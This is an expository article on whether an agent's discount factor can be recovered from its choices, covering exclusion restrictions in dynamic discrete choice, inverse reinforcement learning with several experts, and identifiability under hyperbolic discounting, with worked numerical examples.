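An observer can estimate everything here except γ. For each γ that solves the equation, there are rewards that reproduce the agent's choices exactly and satisfy the exclusion restriction, so the choices contain no further information about γ.

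### Why 0.34 and 0.95 both fit

Abbring and Daljord's first example has three states and two actions. The agent takes action 1 with probability 50% in state 1, 49% in state 2 and 10% in state 3, and otherwise takes the anchor. Action 1 has the same reward in states 1 and 2. These are the dynamics that matter:

| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 in state 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
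| Action 1 in state 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Anchor in state 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Anchor in state 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Anchor in state 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | −0.65 | 0.90 | −0.25 |

The log-odds of action 1 are 0 in state 1 and −0.04 in state 2, so the response is 0.04. The entries of D add up to zero, which means that only differences between the values of states matter. The right-hand side of the moment condition becomes

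γ × { 0.25 [V(2) − V(3)] − 0.65 [V(1) − V(2)] }

The part in curly brackets is the change in prospects, and it depends on γ too:

| γ | V(2) − V(3) | V(1) − V(2) | Change in prospects | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.549 | 0.028 | 0.119 | 0.040 |
| 0.75 | 0.528 | 0.061 | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| 0.95 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.042 | 0.040 |

The patient agent (γ = 0.95) gives much more weight to its future prospects than the impatient one (γ = 0.34), but its prospects change much less. The change is smaller because state 1 is better than state 2 by about 0.02 per step, and the anchor keeps the agent in the same state 90% of the time. The impatient agent values this advantage as if it lasted 1.4 steps, and the patient agent values it as if it lasted almost seven. Taking action 1 in state 1 often loses this advantage, so patience makes action 1 less attractive there and cancels part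 of the response.

The two solutions imply different rewards. The reward for action 1 in states 1 and 2 is 0.08 if γ is 0.34, and 0.28 if γ is 0.95. If the agent learned that its next choice was its last, so that only the immediate reward counted, it would take action 1 in state 1 with probability 52% under the first solution and 57% under the second.

### Magnac and Thesmar's current values

Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 paper contains a restriction that does give a single answer. They compare two plans: take action 1 now and the anchor next, or take the anchor both times. After that, the agent is free to choose. The *current value* of action 1 is the difference in value between the two plans, leaving out the gain m from being free to choose at the second step. If the current value is the same in states x and y, the moment condition shrinks to

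L(x) − L(y) = γ D m

In the example D m is 0.129, so γ = 0.04/0.129 = 0.31.

The restriction is hard to justify. Despite its name, the current value includes part of the future, because the two plans can leave the agent in different places, so it depends on the dynamics and on γ. In the example, action 1 would have to be worth about 0.003 more in state 1 than in state 2, exactly enough to offset the later consequences. One can argue that loyalty points don't make petrol more useful, but it is hard to think of a similar argument for this equality.

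Abbring and Daljord complain that applied papers often cite Magnac and Thesmar's result as if it covered ordinary exclusion restrictions. Bayer and colleagues did so in a 2016 study of where households choose to live. They used a neighbourhood's past amenities, which help predict its future but do not affect what it is like to live there now. This is an exclusion restriction on the reward, and such restrictions in general only narrow γ to a set of values.

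The model can also fit the data under one restriction but not the other. If the agent in the example takes action 1 in state 2 with probability 48% instead of 49%, the response doubles to 0.08. Magnac and Thesmar's restriction then gives γ = 0.72. The exclusion restriction on rewards, which allowed two solutions at 49%, now allows none, because no γ can produce a response above about 0.044.

### How many solutions there can be

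If the response or D m is nonzero, Abbring and Daljord's Theorem 1 implies that the solutions are isolated, meaning that each has a gap around it, and that only finitely many lie below any cutoff less than 1. The proof uses the series I + γP₀ + γ²P₀² + … to show that the difference between the two sides of the moment condition is a real analytic function of γ. Unless such a function is constant, its zeros cannot bunch together, except possibly at the edge of its domain.

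Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) later showed, in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, that the moment condition has no more solutions than there are states. Multiplying out the inverse matrix turns the condition into a polynomial equation in γ whose degree is at most the number of states. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, show that γ = 1 is always a root. The model rules out γ = 1, so the limit is one fewer than the number of states. The three-state example reaches this limit. Dividing out the root at 1 leaves 0.125γ² − 0.161γ + 0.040 = 0, which has solutions 0.34 and 0.95.

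For a model with 90 states, like Rust's, a limit of 89 solutions is too high to be much use. Theorem 2 gives a much lower limit for problems with *finite dependence*, in which the effects of a choice wear off. Suppose the agent takes either action a or the anchor now, and then takes the anchor for the next ρ periods. If the probabilities of ending up in each state are the same either way, and this holds in both x and y, then the later terms of the series cancel and there are at most ρ solutions. With one-period dependence (ρ = 1), the moment condition is linear in γ and has only one solution.

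### Engines that wear before they fail

Engine replacement has one-period dependence. If the manager replaces the engine next month, he will have a new one whatever he does this month, so this month's choice has no effect after that.

Adding a third stage to the earlier two-state example shows how this identifies γ. If the manager keeps a new engine, it becomes worn with probability 0.1 each month, and if he keeps a worn engine, it starts failing with probability 0.1. A failing engine stays that way until he replaces it. New and worn engines cost the same to run, and replacement costs the same at every stage. In this example, he replaces 1% of new engines, 2% of worn ones and 10% of failing ones each month.

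A myopic manager would replace new and worn engines equally often. This one replaces worn engines twice as often because they are closer to failing. The log-odds of keeping an engine are 4.60 for a new one and 3.89 for a worn one, a response of 0.70. The anchor's terms in D cancel, because replacement leads to the same place from every stage, which leaves

D m = 0.9 [m(new) − m(worn)] + 0.1 [m(worn) − m(failing)] = 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.78

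so γ = 0.70/0.78 = 0.90.

This estimate depends on the assumption that new and worn engines cost the same to run. If a worn engine costs 0.1 more each month, then 0.1 of the response comes from the current reward, and γ is 0.60/0.78 = 0.77. Both explanations fit the manager's choices perfectly. Abbring and Daljord use Rust's buses to illustrate one-period dependence but doubt that the exclusion restriction holds there, because running costs would have to be exactly equal at two different mileages.

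Their example of a firm that enters and leaves a market also has one-period dependence, as long as leaving costs nothing. But if entering is also free, the firm can ignore the future and operate whenever doing so is profitable, so its choices reveal nothing about γ. A response can be informative only if present choices have later consequences that the agent might care about.

Some problems without finite dependence still have only one discount factor that fits the data. In another of their examples, a woman gains experience by working and may lose it if she stops. Working is equally unpleasant for novices and learners, and rewarding only for experienced workers. Learners still work more often than novices (56% of the time against 44%) because they are closer to the higher reward and have experience to lose. The predicted response rises steadily with γ, so only γ = 0.80 fits. Magnac and Thesmar's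 restriction would require a γ of about 2.

### Combining and testing restrictions

A single argument often justifies many exclusion restrictions. For example, if the points in a reward scheme don't affect the usefulness of petrol, they don't affect it at any price, so there is a restriction for each price. Each restriction has its own moment condition, and the true discount factor γ must satisfy them all. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, the first condition has solutions 0.17 and 0.90, and the second has solutions 0.07 and 0.90, so γ must be 0.90, the only value that solves both.

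The common solution is harder to spot in real data. Abbring and Daljord changed the choice probabilities in this example so slightly that the probabilities stayed the same to two decimal places. The solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 for one condition and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, which if anything suggests a low γ. They recommend reporting every γ that comes close to satisfying both conditions, which in this example includes all values from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91.

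Daljord and two co-authors used many restrictions at once to study American households' purchases of margarine. Today's price of a rival brand doesn't affect how much a household likes the brand it buys, but it helps to predict next week's prices. That prediction matters to a household that looks ahead, because buying a brand makes the household more attached to it. Abbring and colleagues report that this argument yields 3,400 usable pairs of states and that the estimate of γ was 0.41 per week. At that rate, a dollar four weeks away is worth less than three cents today. It is hard to believe that people treat money in general this way, but they may well do little planning when they buy margarine.

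Exclusion restrictions also make the model testable. If no γ between 0 and 1 satisfies them, as in the example with 48%, at least one assumption is wrong. A false restriction can still pass the test, as it would with the worn engines.

### Other ways to narrow down γ

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) compares an agent's choices in the same state at different dates, instead of comparing different states. If the rewards and dynamics don't change over time but the choices do, the agent's prospects must have changed, perhaps because a contract is running out.

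In their example, a firm can repair a machine that is in good or worn condition. Without a repair, the machine will be worn at the next date with probability 0.25 if it is good now and 0.75 if it is worn now. A repair lowers both probabilities by 0.20. The firm repairs a good machine 25.2%, 27.2% and 33.6% of the time at three successive dates. Write v₂, v₃ and v₄ for the value of a worn machine minus the value of a good one at dates 2, 3 and 4. The log-odds of repair differ by −0.106 between dates 1 and 2, and by −0.305 between dates 2 and 3. Dividing by −0.20 gives

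γ(v₂ − v₃) = 0.529 and γ(v₃ − v₄) = 1.525

With only the first equation, any γ would fit, because a larger change in value could offset a smaller γ. The second equation lets us compute v₂ − v₃ separately. A machine's current condition changes its chance of being worn next time by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the soft Bellman equation gives v₂ − v₃ = 0.5 × 1.525 − 0.102 = 0.661, where −0.102 is the change in m between dates 2 and 3 for a worn machine relative to a good one. So γ = 0.529/0.661 = 0.80. The observer doesn't need to know what happens after the third date. Problems with more states can need more dates, and if the firm's choices never change, every γ fits.

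Hao and colleagues narrow the range of possible γ by making assumptions about the shape of the reward function. Economic theory often implies that profit rises with some variable, or that the rise slows as the variable grows, even when it does not give a formula. Each such assumption rules out any value of γ that implies rewards inconsistent with it. They applied this method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For farmers who plant corn after corn about 40% of the time, assuming only that the reward rises with market profitability puts γ between 0.681 and 0.848. The values that most studies assume, between 0.9 and 0.99, would be too high for these farmers.

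This approach can also work without an anchor. In a simulated market where the observer doesn't know how much money a firm recovers when it leaves, Hao and colleagues' restrictions identify the true γ of 0.95, even in versions where they can't identify the firm's costs.

### When the distribution of the shocks is unknown

The moment condition relies on the softmax formula, which assumes extreme value shocks. Any other known distribution would also work, but each can give a different γ. Norets and Tang show that every γ fits when the distribution is left unspecified. Their result is for rewards with a known form, but the engine example shows why exclusion restrictions are vulnerable to the same problem.

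The manager replaces 1% of new engines, 2% of worn ones and 10% of failing ones. Under the softmax formula, the log-odds of keeping an engine fall 2.4 times as far from worn to failing as from new to worn, and this ratio gives a γ of 0.90. If the difference between the two shocks were normally distributed instead, the ratio would be 2.8 and γ would be 0.87, so choosing between these two common distributions makes little difference. But a distribution with an unusual enough shape could make the ratio 10 and γ about 0.55. If the observer knows nothing about the shape, these replacement rates are consistent with any γ between 0 and 1.

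## Experts who share a reward but plan over different horizons

Doctors in intensive care must decide how quickly to wean a patient off a ventilator. Weaning early gets the patient breathing unaided sooner but risks a setback, and some doctors wean much more aggressively than others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats such doctors as experts who agree on what is good for a patient and differ only in how far ahead they plan. A doctor who weans aggressively gives more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition, which corresponds to a small γ.

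Under an exclusion restriction, one agent gains the same reward in two states. If doctors share a reward function, they all gain the same reward as each other for any given action in any given state. Assuming a shared reward function is much stronger, and it gives an observer many more equations to work with.

### Two doctors with known discount factors

For a softmax agent, writing out Q in α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) gives Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a policy:

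r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s')

V can be any function of the state, so one doctor's policy cannot settle the reward.

Now suppose that Dr Long, with discount factor γ₁, and Dr Short, with a smaller discount factor γ₂, share a reward. Each doctor's policy gives a formula for r(s,a), and the two formulas must agree:

α log [π₁(a|s) / π₂(a|s)] = V₂(s) − V₁(s) + γ₁ Σ p(s'|s,a) V₁(s') − γ₂ Σ p(s'|s,a) V₂(s')

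The observer can measure the left-hand side. The unknowns are V₁ and V₂, two numbers for each state, and there is one equation for each action in each state. Adding a constant c to every reward raises V₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and V₂ by c/(1 − γ₂) without changing anyone's choices, so no data can determine c. Cao and colleagues prove that the doctors' choices determine the reward up to this constant if the equations allow no other change to V₁ and V₂. With n states, this requires the system to have *rank* 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of its equations are independent.

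The condition fails if actions have no effect on what happens next, because then planning ahead makes no difference to behaviour. In problems with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward, the kind Kalman studied, two different discount factors are always enough. Watching the same agent under different dynamics can also supply the second set of equations.

### Counting equations on a small ward

Suppose two doctors, Dr Long (γ = 0.9) and Dr Short (γ = 0.5), treat ventilated patients who are either weak or strong. Each day, the doctor either weans the patient or waits. If the doctor waits, a strong patient has a 0.9 chance of being strong tomorrow and a weak patient has a 0.5 chance. Weaning lowers these chances to 0.7 and 0.1. Both doctors gain 1 from weaning a patient in either condition, and 2 for each day that the patient is strong. With α = 1, Dr Long weans 59% of strong patients and 42%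 of weak ones, while Dr Short weans 67% and 61%.

An observer who knows the dynamics and both discount factors has four rewards to find. Either doctor's choices alone supply two numbers, which leaves two rewards free. Both doctors' choices together supply four equations for four values (strong and weak, for each doctor). The unknowable constant removes one of those values, leaving three to find from the four equations.

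We can use the spare equation to test whether the doctors share a reward. Weaning lowers the chance of being strong tomorrow by 0.4 for a weak patient and by 0.2 for a strong one. So if the doctors differ only in how much they care about tomorrow, their log-odds of weaning must differ twice as much for weak patients as for strong ones. The differences here are 0.77 and 0.38, so a shared reward fits, which it could not do if the ratio were anything other than two.

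To find the rewards, let F be the worth to a doctor today of having a strong patient tomorrow instead of a weak one, F = γ[V(strong) − V(weak)]. For a weak patient, a doctor's log-odds of weaning are the immediate gain minus 0.4F. The gain is the same for both doctors, so F₁ − F₂ = 0.77/0.4 = 1.92. The formula for the soft value gives one more equation for each doctor:

F₁ (1/0.9 − 0.4) = b + 0.33

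F₂ (1/0.5 − 0.4) = b + 0.17

Here b is the extra reward for a day with a strong patient when the doctor waits. If the doctor waits, a strong patient has a 0.9 chance of being strong tomorrow and a weak one has a 0.5 chance; the 0.4 is the difference. The numbers on the right come from how often each doctor waits. The solution is F₁ = 3.28, F₂ = 1.36 and b = 2, which puts the gain from weaning at 1 for both kinds of patient and so recovers the true rewards.

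The answer is less reliable when the doctors' discount factors are close. Solving for F₂ means dividing by 1/γ₂ − 1/γ₁, which is 0.89 here. If Dr Short's γ were 0.85, the divisor would be 0.065, and a small error in the measured choices would cause an error in F₂ about 14 times as large as it does here. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations need to be well conditioned in this sense, since any estimate of a policy contains some error.

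They also tried the method on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Given only the policy for γ = 0.95, their program reproduced it almost perfectly from six different starting guesses but got the rewards wrong. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the program recovered the rewards up to a constant every time, with errors about ten times smaller.

A single agent with a deadline can take the place of several experts with different horizons, because its horizon gets shorter every day. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kuno Kim and colleagues to show that the changes in the agent's choices can determine the reward up to a constant. This requires a reward that stays the same over time, a known γ and a known payoff at the deadline. The agent must also be able to reach every state, and its actions must give it enough control over how long it spends in each.

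### When the discount factors are unknown

Nobody knows a doctor's γ in advance. Suppose that the observer is right about Dr Long but thinks Dr Short's γ is 0.8. The same equations still have a solution, and it reproduces both doctors' choices perfectly:

| | Dr Short's γ = 0.5 (true) | Dr Short's γ = 0.8 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from weaning a strong patient | 1.00 | 2.47 |
| Gain from weaning a weak patient | 1.00 | 3.94 |
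| Extra reward for a day with a strong patient | 2.00 | 7.22 |
| Weak patients weaned once weaning is safe | 73% | 98% |

The last row is a forecast. If a new technique meant that weaning a weak patient no longer affected the chance of recovery, only the immediate gain would matter. Both doctors would then wean 73% of weak patients, but the observer would predict 98%.

In this example, any two different discount factors fit. The spare equation doesn't help because it doesn't involve γ. A third doctor wouldn't help either, since her choices would add one usable equation for the reward and one new unknown, her own γ. In a larger problem with n states, a third doctor can add up to n − 1 usable equations and still only one unknown. Yao and colleagues note more generally that the number of equations grows faster than the number of unknowns as experts are added. If the assumed discount factors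 are wrong, the observer may find that no reward fits and so notice the mistake, but may also find exactly one reward that fits, which may be wrong.

### Linear programming with several experts

Yao and colleagues developed two methods for estimating the reward and the discount factors together, both for rewards that depend only on the state. One is for optimal experts and builds on an algorithm by Ng and Russell. Among the rewards that satisfy their linear inequalities for a given γ, that algorithm looks for the one that maximises the gap in value between the expert's action and the next-best action, summed over all states. Maximising this gap rules out a reward of zero everywhere, under which every action ties. The algorithm also caps the size of each reward and penalises large ones. Because the whole problem is linear, linear programming solves it quickly.

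The obvious extension, summing the gaps over all the experts and also searching for the best discount factors, can go badly wrong, as it did in Yao and colleagues' toy problem. An agent can go straight to a final state worth 10, or stop on the way at a place worth 6 or one worth 7. Any move can fail, and the move to the 7 fails most often. An optimal expert goes straight to the end if γ is below 0.43, stops at the 6 if γ is between 0.43 and 0.88, and tries for the 7 if γ is higher.

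Given one expert of each kind, the extended method returned discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, with a reward of 10 in the final state and nothing elsewhere. An agent with γ = 1 is indifferent to when it arrives, so all three routes tie, and the last two experts' choices count as optimal only because the inequalities allow ties. The expert with γ = 0 prefers the direct route by 9.5, so the three gaps total 9.5, compared with at most about 6 under the true rewards.

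Yao and colleagues repaired the method by requiring that each expert's policy be strictly better than every other expert's in at least one state. Linear programs cannot handle strict inequalities directly, so the repaired method works in two stages. For a given set of discount factors, it first identifies which of the experts' choices some reward could make strictly best, and rejects the discount factors if two experts remain indistinguishable. It then picks the reward that maximizes the smallest margin by which these choices are best, so a large margin for one choice can no longer make up for ties elsewhere.

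This calculation is repeated for each combination of discount factors tried, much as Rust solved the Bellman equation again for each set of costs he tried. Trying every combination of three discount factors in steps of 0.01 would take about a million runs. Yao and colleagues instead used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next combination. In the toy problem, it reached the best score within 100 runs.

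### Why maximum likelihood fails here

Their other method extends maximum causal entropy IRL to softmax experts whose γ is unknown. When γ is known, maximum causal entropy IRL is equivalent to maximising the likelihood, which programs usually do because it is easier. Yao and colleagues prove that this equivalence does not hold when γ is unknown. The most likely reward and discount factors may not reproduce the experts' policies.

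The problem arises because this likelihood multiplies the log-probability of the choice at step t by γᵗ, so changing γ changes the score even if the predictions stay the same. If an expert chooses evenly between two actions forever, each choice has a log-probability of −0.69, and the discounted total is −0.69/(1 − γ), which is −6.9 for γ = 0.9 and −1.4 for γ = 0.5. The lower γ gets a better score even though the predictions are no better. Rust's likelihood doesn't have this flaw because it gives every choice the same weight.

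Yao and colleagues therefore returned to the original entropy problem and used another two-level search. At the inner level, they fix a set of discount factors and look for a shared reward that makes every expert collect the right amount of each feature. At the outer level, they again use Bayesian optimisation, this time to find discount factors for which such a reward exists.

### What a third expert adds

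Yao and colleagues tested both methods on three simulated problems with three experts each, not on the decisions of real doctors. The problems were the toy problem, a grid with a small reward nearby and a large one far away, and a grid where the quickest route to the reward ran along a cliff.

They first tested discount factors in steps of 0.01 to see which could fit the softmax experts' exact policies. With two experts in the toy problem, every pair of different discount factors had exactly one reward that fitted. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, in all three problems.

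To measure how much this affected prediction, Yao and colleagues drew 100 random sets of dynamics and discount factors and calculated how much of the achievable value an agent would lose by planning with the learned reward. About 40% of the rewards that fitted two experts led to a loss of more than half that value. With three experts, the average loss for the linear programming method was 0.9% in the toy problem, 3.9% in the grid with two rewards and zero on the cliff. For the entropy method, the corresponding losses were 21%, 4% and zero.

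The methods were worse at estimating the discount factors themselves. In the toy problem, the softmax experts' true values were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, and the entropy method returned 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98. On the cliff, the true values were 0, 0.2 and 0.52, and the estimates were 0, 0.31 and 0.55. Both methods put the experts in the right order every time, so an observer could tell who was more patient but not by how much. Yao and colleagues note that the entropy method matches features only to within a tolerance, so it accepts discount factors that an exact calculation would exclude. Real data would require some tolerance too, because nobody observes a policy exactly.

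### Learning γ from a single agent

In *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Giwa and Lee (2021) tried to estimate both the reward and γ from one agent's behaviour. They assumed that the probability of a path is proportional to exp(U), where U is the path's discounted reward, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the states. Their algorithm starts with random weights and a random γ, then adjusts both to make the observed paths more likely.

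On a 5-by-5 grid, the estimates of γ were within about 0.02 of the true value when few squares had rewards and within 0.03 when many did. In one of the harder cases, where the true γ was 0.8, more data improved the estimate from 0.79 with 150 paths to 0.80 with 240. In a larger world with 121 states, the algorithm recovered a γ of 0.45 exactly and estimated 0.88 as 0.89.

These results don't contradict the proof that any γ can fit a single policy, because that proof lets every action in every state have its own reward. Giwa and Lee's features rule this out. If a feature is worth the same wherever it appears, agents starting from different squares face the same reward at different delays, and how quickly their interest falls with distance reveals γ. The example of the mouse with two corridor lengths worked the same way. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the list of features.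 Giwa and Lee acknowledge that different combinations of weights and γ can make the data equally likely, and argue that this is less of a problem when few states have rewards.

In the master's thesis *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng (2023) found several errors in Giwa and Lee's method. The algorithm needs the probability that the agent is in each state at each time step, because γ weights each step differently, but their formula used probabilities that didn't depend on time. Giwa and Lee also claimed that the likelihood has a single peak when no reward is negative. Zheng could not prove this and found in experiments that the likelihood is neither concave nor convex, so an algorithm that always moves uphill may stop at the wrong answer.

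Zheng notes that γ in Giwa and Lee's path formula can be interpreted as the rate at which the environment's rewards fade, in which case it doesn't measure the agent's attitude to the future. In one of Zheng's examples, an agent can leave a room for a reward of 1 or move to another room, where it has the same choice again. With γ = 0.1, a softmax agent leaves 70% of the time at each step. Under the path formula, an agent with two steps leaves 56% of the time at the first and, if it hasn't left, 52% at the second. The formula shrinks the later reward without shrinking the randomness, so later choices get closer to 50/50.

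### Vervet monkeys on five platforms

Zheng applied a corrected version of the method to wild vervet monkeys. In a field experiment by Arseneau-Robar and colleagues, five platforms stood in a pentagon, 5 metres apart. Four held three corn kernels each, and the fifth held half a banana in a container. In Zheng's model, a monkey receives a reward for food minus a penalty for distance, and food and distance each have one unknown weight. The banana is worth 20 times as much as a helping of corn in the model, a ratio based on separate tests of the monkeys' preferences.

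Zheng concluded that monkeys foraging alone are farsighted and care only about the banana. When two monkeys competed, they valued immediate rewards much as lone monkeys did, but how much they valued the future depended on their social rank. The competition model includes the rival's likely moves in the dynamics. A monkey may rush to the banana because it fears losing it, and without the rival in the model, that fear could look like impatience.

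γ is recoverable here because the model assumes that a banana is worth the same at the first stop as at the fifth, and that a metre always costs the same. But the field notes didn't record how long the monkeys spent travelling or eating corn, so the model counts each move between platforms as one step, whatever its length. Its γ therefore measures patience per platform visited. A monkey that discounts by the minute would need a different model, especially as getting the banana out of its container takes time.

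### When a shorter horizon gives a better policy

All of this work estimated γ to find the agent's own discount factor. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) instead chose γ to copy an expert as closely as possible from a few demonstrations. They found that a γ lower than the expert's often works better.

Their explanation is overfitting. A program that looks far ahead can explain a handful of choices in many different ways, and most of them will be wrong about states where it hasn't seen the expert act. A program with a short horizon has fewer explanations to choose from. Xu and colleagues express this as a limit on how much value the learned policy loses compared with the expert's, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

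loss ≤ [2M / (1 − γ)²] √[log(n|Π_γ| / 2δ) / 2N] + M(γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)]

- M is the largest possible reward, n is the number of states and N is the number of demonstrated choices.
- γ₀ is the expert's discount factor and γ is the one that the program uses.
- |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ under the rewards being considered.

The square-root term is the error from limited data, which grows with γ and shrinks as N increases. The other term is the error from planning less far ahead than the expert. It falls to zero when γ reaches γ₀, so the best γ balances the two errors.

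This argument has two weaknesses. Xu and colleagues prove that |Π_γ| grows with γ from a single policy at γ = 0, but this starting point holds only if all the candidate rewards agree on which action gives the highest immediate reward in each state. If rewards can be any function of state and action, a program with γ = 0 can already fit every policy. The bound is also very loose. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, it allows a loss of 90M from the shorter horizon alone, when no policy can collect more than 100M in total reward.

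The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues tested linear programming IRL and maximum entropy IRL on four kinds of grid task, with ten random versions of each and an expert whose γ was always 0.99. They counted as errors the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. The γ that gave the fewest errors was below 0.99 in every task and for every amount of data. With few demonstrations, errors typically fell as γ rose, then climbed steeply.

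They chose γ by cross-validation, which doesn't require knowing the expert's policy. They learned a reward from 80% of the demonstrations at each of 20 values of γ, then kept the value that best predicted the other 20%. The resulting policies were almost as good as those from a γ chosen with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and clearly better than those from the true γ.

But the chosen γ is a poor measure of the expert's patience. For linear programming IRL, it was high when demonstrations were very scarce, because looking further ahead helped predict what the expert would do in unfamiliar states. It dropped sharply as demonstrations accumulated, then gradually rose again. The expert's own γ was 0.99 throughout. An observer who took the cross-validated γ for the expert's would have concluded that the expert became less patient and then more patient, when only the number of demonstrations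 had changed.

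## A gym membership and agents who discount hyperbolically

People sometimes buy a gym membership intending to use it, then stay at home. Hyperbolic discounting can explain this change of mind, which a single discount factor γ can't. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example with k = 1. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. The agent can go home at any point before exercising, for a reward of 0.

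| | Buying | Exercising | Benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before buying | −1 | −16 × 1/2 = −8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | +1 |
| After buying | already paid | −16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | −1 |

Before buying, the agent thinks the whole plan is worth 1 more than going home. Once it has the membership, it thinks exercising is worth 1 less than going home, although it has learned nothing new.

The benefit always comes one step after the exercise, so exercising is worthwhile if the benefit's discount weight is more than 16/30, or about 0.53, of the exercise's weight. For the hyperbolic agent, this ratio is 2/3 before buying and 1/2 after, so exercising seems worthwhile before buying but not after. For an exponential agent, the ratio is γ both times. With these rewards, an optimal exponential agent buys a membership and exercises if γ is above 0.59 and otherwise doesn't buy, so it never buys a membership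 and then goes home.

Exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. An agent will pass up a reward at step t for a larger one at step t + 1 only if the second is large enough to make up for its lower weight, which depends on the ratio of the two weights. If that ratio changes with t, there is some pair of rewards for which the agent will switch its choice as the date approaches. The ratio is the same at every t only if the weights are proportional to γᵗ.

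*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) gives the example of a choice between $1 on one day and $1.10 on the next. If time is measured in days and k is above 0.1, a hyperbolic agent takes the dollar when it is available today, but waits for the $1.10 when both dates are a year away. People can behave similarly. In an example from Richard Thaler's 1981 work, some people choose one apple today over two tomorrow, but most would wait the extra day for two apples if the single apple were a year away.

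### Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents

If an agent's preferences change over time, it is no longer obvious what the best policy is. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent:

- A *resolute* agent makes the best plan as judged from the start and sticks to it. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A *naive* agent makes the best plan as judged from the present, takes the first step, and then plans again. It buys the membership because it expects to exercise, then goes home.
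- A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will really do later and chooses the best action given that prediction. It knows that it would go home after buying, which would cost it 1 for nothing, so it doesn't buy.

With exponential discounting, all three are the same as an ordinary optimal agent.

A resolute agent may need to know the time as well as the state. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent chooses between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 at the next step. If it starts at this choice, it takes the 2, because the 3 is worth only 1.5. If it reaches the same choice two steps after starting, it waits, because the 2 is worth 2/3 from the start and the 3 is worth 3/4. *Decoupling Time and Risk* says that Fedus and colleagues overlooked this need for time-dependent policies when they tried to bring hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning in 2019. A version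 that took account of time reached high returns faster.

A sophisticated agent is in effect playing a game against its future selves, and the game may not have a simple solution. Suppose an agent can set off on a long journey to a reward of 100, or take a snack worth 1 and almost certainly face the same choice again two steps later. Setting off now is worth 3.3. If the agent expects to set off next time, having one snack first is worth about 4.1, so it should take the snack. If it expects to choose the snack every time, snacking is worth only 3.0, so it should set off now. Neither always snacking nor always setting off is consistent with the agent's own forecast, so a sophisticated agent that follows the same rule at every visit has to choose at random.

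### What the behaviour of such agents reveals

To work out how much an observer can learn from these agents, Skalse and Abate use a framework that Skalse and other colleagues introduced in 2022. A *behavioural model* is a function that takes a reward and returns the policy of an agent with that reward. The model includes the dynamics, the discounting and the temperature. A *reward transformation* turns one reward into another. A behavioural model determines the reward "up to" a set of transformations if two rewards produce the same policy exactly when one of these transformations turns the first into the second. An observer with unlimited data can then narrow the possible rewards down to those that these transformations can produce from the true one, but no further. For exponential softmax agents, the set of transformations includes potential shaping.

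Skalse and Abate define softmax versions of all three agents. With α = 1, the naive agent buys the membership 73% of the time, because buying seems worth 1 more than going home. The sophisticated agent buys it 27% of the time, because buying seems worth 1 less. Once they have the membership, both exercise 27% of the time.

An observer who mistakes one kind of agent for the other will infer the wrong reward. Suppose the observer knows every reward except the one for buying, and sees a naive agent buy 73% of the time. If the observer assumes that the agent is sophisticated, and so expected to go home, the observer must conclude that buying a membership is itself worth +1, when its true reward is −1.

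The mathematical results are for *episodic* environments, which are certain to end within a fixed number of steps. Hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite, so a steady reward that never ended would have infinite value. Skalse and Abate prove that a naive agent's policy determines its reward up to *naive potential shaping*, which is any change to the rewards that lowers the Q-values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, though the amount can differ between states. These Q-values are calculated as a naive agent would, assuming that it will follow its current plan. An equivalent result holds for sophisticated agents, with their own Q-values.

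For example, we can add 20 to the reward for buying the membership and subtract 40 from the reward for each action at the gym. The rewards are then +19 for buying, −56 for exercising and −40 for going home from the gym. At the gym, the discounted value of exercising is still 1 less than that of going home. When the agent is deciding whether to buy, the loss of 40 is one step away and has weight 1/2, so it cancels the gain of 20. Naive and sophisticated agents therefore both behave as they did before.

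The usual formula for potential shaping relies on exponential discounting, where the weight on a reward two steps away is the one-step weight squared, so the effect of a change can be passed back one state at a time. It doesn't work with hyperbolic discounting, where the two-step weight is 1/3 but the one-step weight squared is 1/4. Skalse and Abate therefore build the new reward backwards from the end of the episode, recalculating the value of the whole remaining path at each state. They don't have an exact description of the ambiguity for resolute agents, whose policies can depend on time.

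### Using a reward with a different discount function

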